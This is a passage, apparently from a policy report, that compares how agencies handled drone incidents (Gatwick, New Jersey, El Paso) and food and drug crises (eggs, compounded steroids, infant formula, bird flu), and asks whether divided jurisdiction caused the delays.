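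Judge William Young found that all four parts of the ordinance that Singer challenged conflicted with federal law. The FAA required small drones to stay below 400 feet, and Newton required them to stay above 400 feet unless every landowner along the route agreed, so a pilot who obeyed both could hardly fly at all. The rest of the ordinance stayed in force, and under Young's ruling towns may still regulate drones if their rules do not obstruct federal ones. Newton dropped its appeal, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so it is still uncertain exactly which local rules are allowed.

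### Why police could not bring a drone down

Newton's ordinance concerned ordinary drone flights. If a drone hovered over a packed stadium, other laws made almost every effective police response a possible federal crime.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists laws that police officers risked breaking when they acted against a drone. Intercepting the radio link between a drone and its pilot to locate the pilot could violate the wiretap laws. Jamming the link could violate laws that protect radio and satellite signals, and taking over the controls could count as computer hacking. Shooting the drone down could violate the law against destroying aircraft, which carries up to twenty years in prison. Officers could lawfully watch the drone and look for the pilot on foot.

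Congress had not written these laws with drones in mind, but they did protect people, because a jammer can disrupt a passing airliner's navigation and a disabled drone can fall on people below.

### The laws of 2018 and 2025

Congress made exceptions gradually. In 2016 it let the Defense and Energy departments stop drones that threatened some of their sites. The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of October 2018 let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security do the same to protect a defined set of facilities and events. Local police had to work through the FBI, for example as deputised members of its task forces.

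In April 2022 the White House asked Congress to extend the power to state and local police, but Congress took more than three and a half years to do so. Some legislators worried about privacy and others about the safety of airliners, and the House committees on homeland security, the judiciary and transportation shared jurisdiction. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from each. The SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*. The act covers state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison officers, and it lets federal officers act away from the protected sites when they need to enforce the law or protect the public.

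A joint rule from the Justice and Homeland Security departments, in effect since 1 July 2026, sets strict conditions. Officers need one of two certificates. An online course qualifies them to detect and track drones and to warn pilots. To disable a drone, they must complete a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Their agency must also use equipment from an approved list, write a plan for each operation and notify the centre in advance. The agency must tell the FAA within five minutes when officers switch on a system that can stop a drone. Officers may use the system only against a credible threat and in proportion to it, and the agency must report what happened within 48 hours.

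By 1 July the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The United States has about 18,000 state and local police agencies, so about one agency in 390 had a trained officer. The football World Cup had begun three weeks earlier. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that federal agencies had counted more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues by 20 June. The departments admitted in the rule that federal resources were too small for the threat.

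Because only one school trains local police to counter drones, the federal government controls how quickly they can use their new powers, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress in June that the school had more applicants than places, FedScoop reported. In October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more training (Walsh (2026), *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members own many of the sites at risk, noted that the attorney general could already authorise other training sites under the rule (Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*).

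Congress has therefore filled most of the legal gap, and the main obstacle is now weak capacity. Detection is in better shape because the course is free and online. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department also clarified which detection tools police can use without breaking surveillance laws, but the approved ways of stopping a drone remain limited (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*).

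### Gatwick, December 2018

At about 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, a security officer at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, reported a drone. The airport closed its only runway within minutes. Sussex Police led the investigation, and nobody disputed their role. The next day, the government sent in the armed forces with detection equipment that neither the airport nor the police had. New sightings kept the runway shut for most of the next 33 hours, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers.

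Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them compensation. Days after the first sighting, a senior officer suggested that there might never have been a drone, though the police later judged many of the witnesses credible. The police closed the investigation in September 2019 without identifying a pilot.

The airport could shut the runway without asking anyone, but it could not reopen it until somebody could give a reasonable assurance that the sky was clear. A dispute over jurisdiction did not lengthen the closure, and better detection equipment on site would have shortened it far more than a different division of powers.

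### New Jersey, November 2024 to January 2025

Around 18 November 2024, residents of northern New Jersey began reporting large drones at night, some near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. They called local police, who passed the reports to the state police and the FBI. Within about a week, the FAA banned drones over the arsenal and Donald Trump's golf club at Bedminster.

The FBI publicly asked for tips on 3 December. By then, mayors were pressing Governor Phil Murphy for answers, and he was pressing Washington. On 10 December an FBI official told a House hearing that the bureau did not know who was flying the drones. Two days later the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no evidence of a threat and that many of the sightings were of crewed aircraft.

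The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the FAA and the Pentagon gave a fuller joint answer on 16 December, four weeks after the first reports. The FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, and only about 100 had produced leads worth following. The agencies attributed the sightings to lawful drones, police drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA nevertheless banned drones over 22 New Jersey communities from 18 December until 17 January. The ban made any drone still flying there easier to treat as suspicious, though it could not stop a hostile pilot.

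On 28 January 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, announced that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes. If she was right, the FAA, which controls the airspace, had much of the answer for ten weeks while mayors, a governor and members of Congress asked for it. But Leavitt released no flight records and did not explain the sightings that the agencies had attributed to crewed aircraft.

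A turf dispute does not explain the four weeks. Nobody contested the FBI's lead or the FAA's control of the airspace, and officials found no harm from the drones that an earlier order could have prevented. The public needed to know what the objects were, and identifying them required sensors and access to flight records. New Jersey politicians concluded at the time that local police needed the power to bring drones down, but the power to detect them would have been more useful. Many of the "drones" were aeroplanes with people on board, and officers who freely used a power to bring drones down could have fired on them. The detection power is also the easier part of the 2025 act to put into practice.

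### El Paso, February 2026

The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso because of a weapon that another part of the government had fired at supposed drones. Drones constantly cross the Mexican border, where smugglers use them to carry drugs and watch patrols. The Department of Homeland Security detects about 148 a day within 500 metres of the border, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026). The Army had a high-energy laser near Fort Bliss, the base beside the city, that could burn through a drone in flight. A beam that misses its target keeps going and can blind a pilot, so the FAA wanted to assess the risk before the laser was used. The two agencies were due to discuss it on 20 February.

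The Pentagon did not wait and let officers of Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, use the laser that week without telling the FAA. The times below are local and come mainly from the messages of city and airport staff, which NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* and KVIA's *New texts, emails detail response and confusion* both describe.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier that week | Border officers fire the laser near Fort Bliss |
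| 10 February, just before 9:30 p.m. | A local air traffic manager tells the airport that FAA headquarters is closing the airspace for "security" |
| About 10:30 p.m. | The city manager learns of the closure |
| 10:52 p.m. | An airport security manager asks FAA headquarters for more information and gets no immediate reply |
| 11:30 p.m. | The closure takes effect within ten nautical miles of the city, to last until 11:30 p.m. on 20 February |
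| Just after midnight | The airport makes its first public announcement |
| 11 February, about 6:40 a.m. | City staff circulate a federal intelligence assessment that mentions drones from Mexico, their first explanation |
| Just before 7 a.m. | The FAA lifts the closure |

The closure lasted seven and a half hours, and airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures. The mayor told reporters that medical flights had to divert to hospitals about 40 miles away. The closure surprised even Fort Bliss, according to a report from the local newsroom El Paso Matters in the Panhandle Post (2026). The notice warned pilots that the government might use deadly force against an aircraft that posed an imminent threat. The intelligence assessment reached the airport only because someone at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had passed it on.

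Officials then gave conflicting explanations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, announced that the FAA and the military had dealt with a cartel drone incursion and that "the threat has been neutralized". Kim and colleagues reported that Mexico's president had no information about such drones. People familiar with the events told reporters that the real cause was the laser, and that at least one of its targets had been a party balloon. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) relayed a CNN source's count of four balloons, but the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that the laser had hit nothing.

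Officials also disagreed about who had known about the closure beforehand. According to a CNN report on the website of the television station KQ2, one official complained that Duffy had known and told nobody. Another blamed the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, for deciding without alerting the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security. A third source defended Duffy and blamed the people who had fired the laser. All three spoke anonymously and had somebody to protect, so it remains unclear who told whom.

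The Pentagon's power to counter drones comes from section 130i of the federal code on the armed forces. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators on 26 February that this section did not require FAA approval and that the two agencies had been coordinating for 14 months. The FAA's position was that the Pentagon had never supplied the data for a safety assessment. Senator Tammy Duckworth set out both positions in the letter published as *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (2026). She pointed out that section 130i does require the two agencies to assess the risk to airspace together before the military uses the power. Both sides can be partly right, because the law can require a joint assessment without requiring FAA approval. But that leaves open what happens when one agency thinks the assessment is finished and the other does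 not.

The FAA could not order the Army to switch off its laser, so it could only remove the aircraft that the laser might hit. Bedford told officials that the closure would last until the safety questions were resolved, according to the CBS report that DroneXL summarises. The closure notice was due to expire just after the planned meeting, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, calls any link between the expiry and the meeting speculation. If the link is real, the closure was partly a way to press the Pentagon to negotiate, and the people of El Paso bore the disruption.

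Still, the FAA had good reason to close the airspace that night. It had just learned that somebody was firing a laser near a busy airport, and it did not know whether they would fire again. Cancelling fourteen flights was worthwhile to avoid another accident like the collision near Reagan National Airport a year earlier. This is the protection that Landau's defenders of overlap have in mind. If the Pentagon had also controlled civilian airspace, there would have been nobody to object. But the danger did not justify closing the airspace for ten days or leaving hospitals and the mayor without an explanation.

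### Later closures, and no published inquiry

A closure around Santa Teresa, New Mexico, began at the same time as the one over El Paso and stayed in place after El Paso's airspace reopened. It ended on 13 February, and no official reason has emerged, according to the encyclopaedia entry *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*.

On 26 February, near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso, soldiers used the laser against a drone they thought was threatening, but it belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed the airspace there, with an end date of 23 June, according to KFI AM 640's *US Military Accidentally Shot Down Border Patrol Drone Near Texas Border* (2026). The area was smaller this time, and the closure did not affect commercial flights. Within one month, border officers had apparently fired at a balloon they took for a drone, and soldiers had destroyed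 a drone belonging to the officers' own agency. Both groups had far better equipment than a town police force will have, which is a reason to welcome the strict conditions in the SAFER SKIES rule even though they slow its use.

The FAA and the Pentagon held joint laser tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March to address the FAA's safety concerns (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests*). On 13 March Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Transportation, Defense and Homeland Security departments to investigate both incidents together. In June Representative Gabe Vasquez proposed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on its coordination (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*). None of the three inspectors general appears to have published findings by early December, so most of what is known about El Paso still comes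 from anonymous officials and the text messages of airport staff.

The laser went back into use in August, this time in the Rio Grande Valley. It brought down three drones on 25 and 26 August and eleven in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. The military credited the laser with the drop in drone activity, but the period was too short to rule out that smugglers had moved elsewhere. Military officials now described regular coordination with the FAA, and there was no repeat of February's closure.

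### Slow responses and fast, uncoordinated ones

Here are the five dates for each of the three events. The danger at El Paso is the laser, because the FAA acted against it.

| | Gatwick | New Jersey | El Paso |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 19 December 2018, about 9 p.m. | About 18 November 2024 | Week of 10 February 2026: laser fired |
| Recognition as a crisis | Within minutes | By 3 December: FBI appeals for tips | Evening of 10 February |
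| Settlement of who acts | Police lead from the start | FBI leads by 3 December | None that night; agreement signed in November |
| First protective action | Runway closed within minutes | Late November: drone bans at two sites | 10 February, 11:30 p.m.: airspace closed |
| Control | 21 December: flights resume | January 2025: sightings fade | 11 February, just before 7 a.m.: closure lifted |

Jurisdictional delay was zero at Gatwick and in New Jersey, and a few hours at most in El Paso, but the events were very different. In New Jersey the public waited weeks for an answer because agencies with settled roles lacked information or did not share it. In El Paso officials acted the same evening, and their actions caused the trouble. The Pentagon had acted without the FAA, and the FAA then acted without the Pentagon, the city or the hospitals.

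A fast response of this kind needs a different measure, such as how much of an order remains after other agencies have been heard. The FAA ordered a 240-hour closure and lifted it after seven and a half hours. Some reversals are healthy, since an agency that closes airspace before consulting others should expect to shorten many of its closures. But this closure was cut by 97% overnight with no public change in the facts, so the FAA probably could have learned what it needed from a phone call before issuing the order.

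The two problems also need different remedies. A lead agency can shorten a delay in which no agency acts. At El Paso, the agencies instead needed a duty to consult each other. Consulting would have done little harm, since smugglers had been flying drones over the border for years and the meeting was ten days away. The Pentagon could reply that it had already waited 14 months. A duty to consult therefore needs a deadline, and an official above both agencies who settles the dispute if the deadline passes.

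Agencies also need working lines of communication. According to Duckworth's letter, two Army helicopters forced an airliner to abandon its landing near Washington in May 2025, and officials then discovered that the hotline between the airport's control tower and the Pentagon's helicopter pad had not worked for years.

The agencies have started to act together since the autumn. In October the Transportation Department, with the Defense and Homeland Security departments, banned unauthorised drones up to 400 feet within one nautical mile of the Mexican border (Wilkinson, *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern border*, 2026). On 9 November, after negotiations led by a White House task force, the two departments whose agencies had clashed at El Paso signed a memorandum of understanding with the Homeland Security, Energy and Justice departments on testing and using counter-drone weapons. By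 then the FAA had completed its safety assessment of the laser, according to the official announcement summarised in Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

Under the memorandum, the FAA will review new systems "quickly" and share any data that points to a danger. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if the FAA still thinks a system is unsafe, it can take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace. The FAA took that last step at El Paso. The agencies have not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FAA's review has a deadline, whether the military must wait for the review to finish before firing, or who has to warn the city.

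## Food and drug crises: overlap, gaps and a single slow agency

The United States divides power over food and drugs differently for different products. Several agencies oversaw eggs in 2010, when Salmonella made more than 1,900 people ill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had largely left oversight of a Massachusetts pharmacy to the state's pharmacy board before the pharmacy's contaminated injections killed more than 50 people in an outbreak that began in 2012. In 2022, the FDA alone regulated infant formula, and it took almost a year to act on a warning about a factory. Bird flu has spread through dairy cattle since March 2024, and the responsible agency depends on whether the problem is the cow, the milk or the farm worker.

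In each case, officials agreed on who should lead by the time they treated the danger as an emergency. Most of the delay came before then. Divided responsibility explains much of that delay in the first two cases, but the infant formula case shows that a single agency in charge can also lose months.

### Who regulates what

Congress has made the FDA responsible for most foods and nearly all drugs. The Agriculture Department (USDA) regulates meat, poultry and processed egg products, and three of its branches also deal with eggs in the shell. The Food Safety and Inspection Service enforces temperature and labeling rules, the Agricultural Marketing Service grades quality for producers who pay for it, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service protects animal health and tests samples.

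States hold much of the power to act locally. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly advises them and normally sends staff only when a state asks.

| Subject | Federal powers | State powers |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs in the laying barn | FDA sets and enforces safety rules | Agriculture departments may inspect |
| Eggs in the packing plant | Inspection service enforces temperature and label rules; marketing service grades quality | State staff make some visits under federal contract |
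| Medicines that pharmacies mix | FDA can act against contaminated, unapproved or mislabelled drugs | Pharmacy boards license and inspect |
| Infant formula | FDA inspects factories and can order a recall | Health departments investigate infections |
| Live dairy cattle | Animal health service controls movement between states | State veterinarians test and quarantine herds |
| Milk | FDA sets safety standards | State inspectors check dairies |
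| Sick people | CDC advises and tests samples | Health departments investigate and can order control measures |

### The egg recall of 2010

Salmonella can infect a hen's ovaries and enter an egg as it forms, so a clean packing plant can't make eggs from an infected flock safe. In 1998 President Clinton told the agencies to coordinate egg safety from farm to table. Their plan, published in December 1999, instead split the work, giving the FDA the laying barns and the inspection service the packing plants. The FDA took until July 2009 to finish its rule for barns, which applied to the largest farms from 9 July 2010. The inspection service still had not finished its sanitation standards for packing plants in April 2012.

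The largest share of the eggs in the 2010 recall came from Wright County Egg in Iowa, whose barns the FDA had never inspected. Federal graders worked at its packing plant seven days a week, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. One noted on 4 May that "flies need to be controlled", CBS News reported. But the graders were checking shells and yolks for quality. "We look strictly at the quality of the egg, not the safety," a spokesman for the marketing service told Investigate Midwest (*Cracks in the system*, 2013).

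State officials misunderstood what the graders did. In mid-April 2010 Iowa's inspectors made a fifteen-minute courtesy visit and noted that a full inspection was unnecessary because a "full time USDA inspector" was on site. CBS News found that this person was a grader, and graders had no permission to walk through the henhouses.

Other federal employees had better evidence. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012) found that the animal health service's laboratory had identified the dangerous type of Salmonella in samples from the company's barns more than four months before the recall. The laboratory promised its customers confidentiality and told no other agency. Two weeks before the recall, an inspector from the marketing service visited the barns to check the welfare of the hens and saw rodents and deep manure, which the FDA later named as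 the probable cause of the contamination. He was not required to report them to the FDA, and his agency did not do so.

People probably began to fall ill around 1 May. In July the CDC noticed that one strain was unusually common across the country, and investigators traced it to Wright County Egg, which began a recall on 13 August. The company and a second producer eventually recalled more than 500 million eggs. The recalls were voluntary because the FDA could not yet order recalls of most foods.

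If the laboratory had told the FDA in April, the agency would have had a warning weeks before the first illnesses. The auditors concluded only that this might have limited the outbreak. They were right to be cautious, because 320 of the 387 samples the laboratory received between July 2010 and September 2011 tested positive. The inspector who saw the rodents said such conditions were common in laying barns. FDA staff would still have needed a way to decide which of many dirty, infected barns to visit first.

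The auditors mainly blamed the inspection service, the department's lead agency for food safety, for failing to collect and share what its sister agencies knew. The service had long treated the safety of eggs in the shell as the FDA's job. In October 2011 the department's lawyers advised that the service did have power over barns next to packing plants, so it could legally have addressed a problem it had left to the FDA. The service had also been lenient where its authority was undisputed. Companies, including the one behind the recall, repeatedly stored eggs at unsafe temperatures without facing stronger penalties.

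The agencies responded with new agreements in March and December 2011. In the second, which was not enforceable, 13 Agriculture Department agencies promised to tell the FDA about safety problems. The marketing service also began to require producers to tell its graders about positive tests. Congress was already working on a food safety bill, which it passed in December 2010, and the law let the FDA order food recalls. The FDA's inspectors finally visited more than 500 egg farms in 2011 and found significant deficiencies at 40% of them, according to Investigate Midwest's *New egg safety plan reveals cracks in inspection system* (2013).

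### The meningitis outbreak of 2012

A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines for individual patients, such as a liquid version of a pill for a child. States license pharmacies, while the FDA regulates drug manufacturers under much stricter rules. Pharmacies that make thousands of doses without prescriptions resemble manufacturers, and they had long worked in what the Associated Press (2012) called a legal grey area.

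A section of a 1997 law set out when the FDA should leave compounding pharmacies alone. In April 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the section's limits on advertising. A lower court had already held that the rest of the section was invalid without those limits, so the FDA could no longer be sure how far the section still applied. The agency kept its general power over contaminated and unapproved drugs.

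The FDA received reports of illness linked to drugs from the New England Compounding Center (NECC), near Boston, a decade before the 2012 meningitis outbreak, according to the Senate HELP Committee staff report *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012). In March 2002 a doctor told the agency that as many as five patients had fallen ill after injections of an NECC steroid. That August it received reports that at least two patients had been hospitalized with meningitis-like symptoms after injections of methylprednisolone, the drug that would cause the 2012 outbreak. The FDA tested 16 unused vials and found bacteria in five.

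On 5 February 2003 FDA officials met the Massachusetts pharmacy board to discuss whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. They concluded that the evidence pointed to a compounder, which left the matter to the board. The FDA warned of "serious public health consequences" if NECC did not improve. Its inspectors recommended that the state stop production until the company could make its drugs reliably, and that the FDA go to court if the state refused. But the FDA gave the state no deadline and apparently never checked what the state had done.

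The board took a year to reinspect NECC and nineteen months to vote for a public reprimand and probation. NECC's lawyer objected that the publicity would be devastating. In January 2006 the board accepted a private agreement under which NECC hired an outside inspector, who reported serious problems and then declared them largely fixed. Six days after the inspector's final report, a jury convicted two of the inspection firm's senior officers of fraud. The board did not report the agreement to the national association of pharmacy boards, so regulators elsewhere had no easy way to learn of it.

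Evidence that NECC was really a manufacturer kept arriving, but much of it went to the Massachusetts board, which was least able to act on it. Complaints from South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin suggested that the company was soliciting bulk orders, and the board responded with private letters to NECC. FDA inspectors found another violation in September 2004, but the agency did not send a warning letter until December 2006. The letter accused NECC of making unapproved drugs on a large scale and selling drugs without individual prescriptions. The agency answered the company's reply in October 2008 and took no further action until the outbreak. According to a House Republican staff report quoted in American Medical News (2013), officials considered further inspections and enforcement, but these were "repeatedly delayed and ultimately canceled".

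Officials responded much faster once people were dying. A doctor alerted Tennessee's health department on 18 September 2012. By 26 September the department and the CDC had identified the outbreak and traced it to NECC, which recalled three lots of the drug that day. The lots contained more than 17,000 doses, and about 14,000 people in 23 states might have received them. At a 2013 House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, Representative Tim Murphy put the toll at 53 deaths.

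The inquiries disagreed about whom to blame. House Republicans blamed the FDA. House Democrats surveyed all 50 states and criticised their oversight of pharmacies, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The Senate staff's account is more useful because it covers both federal and state regulators. The staff concluded that each had enough power to act and blamed "bureaucratic inertia".

The Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013 restored the 1997 conditions without the advertising limits and created a category of outsourcing facilities, which may make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if they register with the FDA and accept its inspections. Registration is voluntary, and states still supervise ordinary compounding pharmacies. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), a member still described proper oversight as a job for either the FDA or a state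 board.

A dispute over jurisdiction can't account for ten years of inaction, because the regulators divided the work at one meeting. Even if they recognized the problem as early as August 2002, that meeting came within six months. But they gave the job to a board that used its powers timidly, and the FDA, as the backup, had no deadline for stepping in. The uncertain law made it easier for the FDA to defer to the board, but it doesn't explain why the FDA never went to court over drugs its own laboratory had found contaminated.

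### The infant formula recall of 2022

The FDA alone was responsible for the safety of infant formula. It inspects the factories and has long had the power to order a recall, yet it took 363 days to act after the first warning about Abbott Laboratories' factory in Sturgis, Michigan. *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), traces each step.

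A whistleblower first complained to the Labor Department, which forwarded the complaint to the FDA three days later, on 19 February 2021. The FDA had been without a permanent complaint coordinator for more than a year, and a stand-in archived the email by mistake. Staff found it in June 2022, after a journalist asked about it.

On 20 September 2021 the FDA began a routine inspection of Abbott's formula factory. The same day, it received a complaint about a baby who had consumed the company's formula and fallen ill with Cronobacter, a rare bacterium that can kill newborns. The agency had no proper procedure for passing such a complaint to an inspector already on site.

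The whistleblower complained again on 21 October, this time to seven FDA officials. The copies sent by courier never reached the agency's leaders, probably because the mailroom was short of staff. District staff received the complaint by email and began planning an inspection, but no rule required them to alert their superiors. The acting commissioner did not see the complaint until 14 February 2022.

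The FDA took 102 days to begin the inspection. Staff waited 47 days before asking to interview the whistleblower, and the interview took place 15 days after that. Eight days later they told Abbott that inspectors would arrive on 3 January, but they agreed to postpone the visit when the company reported a COVID-19 outbreak. The postponement accounted for most of the remaining 32 days. The inspection began on 31 January, and swab results soon indicated Cronobacter. On 17 February the FDA warned parents, and Abbott recalled the formula and stopped production.

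The FDA counted four babies who were hospitalized with Cronobacter after consuming the formula, and two of them died. It never matched bacteria from the factory to bacteria from the babies, so the formula may not have caused the illnesses. The harm from the shutdown is clearer. Abbott had about 40% of the American market and made about 40% of its formula at Sturgis, so the factory supplied roughly 16% of the country's formula. (*FDA agrees it needs to improve infant formula response*, from Agri-Pulse, mistakenly gives the company's 40% share as the factory's.) By May many parents could not find formula. House investigators later obtained documents indicating, according to The Washington Times (2024), that officials had known of the shortage months before they acted.

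The auditors blamed weak procedures, and their appendices also show how little capacity the FDA had. In fiscal year 2021, 19 of its roughly 4,150 food staff worked on infant formula, with 0.43% of the food budget. The law also did not require manufacturers to tell the FDA when they found dangerous bacteria in formula they had not yet shipped.

Even within the FDA, consumer complaints, whistleblower complaints and medical reports went to different offices, and each office could leave a warning for another to handle. A single food agency would have to solve the same problem internally.

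In May 2022 Abbott accepted a court-approved agreement on how to run its Sturgis factory safely, and the FDA inspected the factory six times by the end of the year. Congress then required the FDA to inspect every formula manufacturer yearly and made manufacturers warn it of interruptions in supply. The FDA also reorganised its food programme. By April 2026 it had dealt with eight of the nine recommendations from auditors at the HHS Office of Inspector General. The one still open was to write procedures for ordering a formula recall, a power the FDA already had during the crisis.

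### Bird flu in dairy cattle since 2024

The Agriculture Department says it first confirmed the H5N1 bird flu virus in a dairy herd on 25 March 2024. Officials already knew roughly how to divide the work. The animal health service dealt with the cattle, the FDA with the milk, and the CDC and state health departments with people. But federal officials could learn little about a farm unless its owner and the state cooperated, and CDC staff could not enter a farm to test the workers without permission.

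On 24 April, after several states had already restricted cattle imports, the department ordered farmers to test dairy cows before moving them between states. The order barely covered herds that stayed where they were, and their owners had little to gain from reporting sick animals. Compensation for lost milk production came only on 10 May, as Think Global Health's *Course Correcting the U.S. Response to Bird Flu* points out.

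Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues, in *Retail milk monitoring of influenza A(H5N1) in dairy cattle, United States, 2024–2025*, tested milk from shops between 13 April and 3 May 2024 and found genetic traces of the virus in 36% of samples. Pasteurisation kills the virus, so the traces did not make the milk dangerous, but they meant that the disease was already widespread and that farmers and officials were missing many infections. In December, 256 days after the first confirmed herd, USDA ordered a national programme of milk testing, which it runs with state veterinarians. Officials could now find infected herds without waiting for a farmer to call. By January 2025 the number of reported infections matched the results from shop milk much more closely.

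There is little evidence of an open turf dispute. Miller, in *How Bureaucratic Infighting, Dairy Industry Lobbying Have Worsened H5N1 Bird Flu Outbreak*, describes a clash between the White House's pandemic office and the Agriculture Department, but his article is an opinion piece and dates the start of the outbreak to 2023, a year too early. His other complaint, that the department both regulates and promotes the dairy industry, is easier to accept. Carrigan's finding that regulators with other duties met their goals less well gives it some support, and the department's first measures required little of farmers.

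The Congressional Research Service's *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* (2025) reported 1,074 infected herds in 17 states by May 2025. It also reported 70 human cases, 41 of them linked to dairy herds, and one death. It identified coordination among federal agencies as an issue for Congress. Experts whom GAO consulted that spring also recommended closer collaboration between agencies on new diseases, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*. Neither document measured how much poor coordination had delayed the response. The response has so far relied mainly on orders and payments under existing law.

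The outbreak is now spreading into new states. Washington State ran more than 7,000 tests over two years without finding the virus, then confirmed infections at two farms on 8 October 2026 and quarantined both, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). Within three weeks, 27 of its dairy farms had tested positive, according to OPB's *Bird flu spreads to Washington dairy farms* (2026). The virus spread even though state officials had the tests and the power they needed and used them promptly.

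Three dairy workers in the same county caught the virus that autumn, and one died. It was the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). In *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds*, Hassanein (2026) reports totals of more than 1,200 cases in cattle, 22 affected states and three human deaths. The farm workers' union told her that officials were undercounting human cases and that immigration enforcement was keeping workers away from health services.

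On 6 November state agriculture officials and veterinarians urged the Agriculture Department to prepare for emergency vaccination of cows, warning that the disease could otherwise become permanent in American herds. Several vaccines are in field trials or awaiting emergency approval. The department licenses animal vaccines itself, so a turf dispute with another agency doesn't explain why cows still have no vaccine more than two and a half years after the first confirmed case.

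### Comparing the four delays

The formula for jurisdictional delay gives zero in all four cases because the lead agency's role was settled before officials recognised an emergency. The waits before and after recognition were very different.

| | Eggs | Meningitis | Infant formula | Bird flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | By mid-April 2010: laboratory identifies Salmonella from the barns | March 2002: doctor reports illnesses | 19 February 2021: whistleblower's complaint reaches FDA | 25 March 2024: first herd confirmed |
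| Recognition as a crisis | July 2010 | 18 September 2012 | 27 January 2022: FDA insists on inspecting despite COVID-19 | 25 March 2024 |
| First protective action | 13 August 2010: recall | 26 September 2012: recall | 17 February 2022: warning and recall | 24 April 2024: national testing order |
| Warning to action | More than 4 months | About 10½ years | 363 days | 30 days |
| Recognition to action | About a month | 8 days | 21 days | 30 days |
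| Power without the other agency? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for moving cattle, no for entering farms |
| Waited for another body? | Yes, Iowa relied on the grader | Yes, FDA deferred to the state board | No | No record of it |
| Quick action after settlement? | No, FDA's barn rule took almost 10 years | No, the board took almost 3 years | No | No, national milk testing took 8 months |

The last row counts from when the agencies divided the work, in 1999 for eggs and 2003 for the pharmacy. In all four cases a body knew the job was its own and still took months or years to do it. This supports the view that a lack of staff, powers and resolve matters more than the boundaries between agencies.

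The row about waiting supports the opposite side. Officials relied on another body in the egg and meningitis cases, and more people fell ill than in the formula case. In Iowa nobody asked for consent or wrote a letter, and only a remark in an inspection record shows that the state was relying on a federal employee with a different job. Officials did not think of themselves as waiting, which is how the regulatory commons that Buzbee described would look from the inside.

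The formula case limits how much of the delay in the egg case can be blamed on overlap. The FDA took 119 days from the whistleblower's second complaint to the recall, with no rival agency involved. The agencies in the egg case took slightly longer, a little over four months from the laboratory result. The comparison is rough, because the FDA had a detailed accusation and the laboratory had only a test result.

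### When a second agency saved time

Overlap did save time in the meningitis outbreak. Neither the FDA nor the Massachusetts board was about to inspect NECC, and the company's own sterility tests had passed the contaminated lots. Tennessee was not responsible for supervising a Massachusetts pharmacy, but it investigated because its residents were ill. Tennessee and the CDC identified the drug in about eight days, so doctors in 23 states could find and monitor patients before many of them became seriously ill. The Senate staff credited this work with reducing the number of deaths.

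This is the kind of redundancy that Landau defended, because a health department's failures are largely independent of a pharmacy board's.

Colorado's regulators noticed the danger from NECC, but Massachusetts, which could close the pharmacy, did nothing with their warning. In 2011 Colorado's pharmacy board ordered NECC to stop supplying drugs without individual prescriptions, which regulators closer to the company had not done. FDA staff received a copy of the order that May and apparently did not pass it to Massachusetts. In July 2012 Colorado's inspectors found NECC's drugs in another hospital and sent Massachusetts photographs while the company was still making contaminated lots. The complaint stayed in the inbox of the Massachusetts board's director.

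Officials also got around a missing power by testing milk from shops, which the FDA could do without farmers' permission. On 23 April 2024 the FDA announced that it had found traces of the virus in this milk. The Agriculture Department issued its testing order the next day, but it was also reacting to evidence from cattle, so the FDA's result may have hastened the order by only a few days.

The egg laboratory could have provided a similar warning if every public and private laboratory had been required to report positive tests. Its managers told the auditors that they had no objection to reporting under such a rule, but that if only their laboratory had to report, companies would send samples elsewhere.

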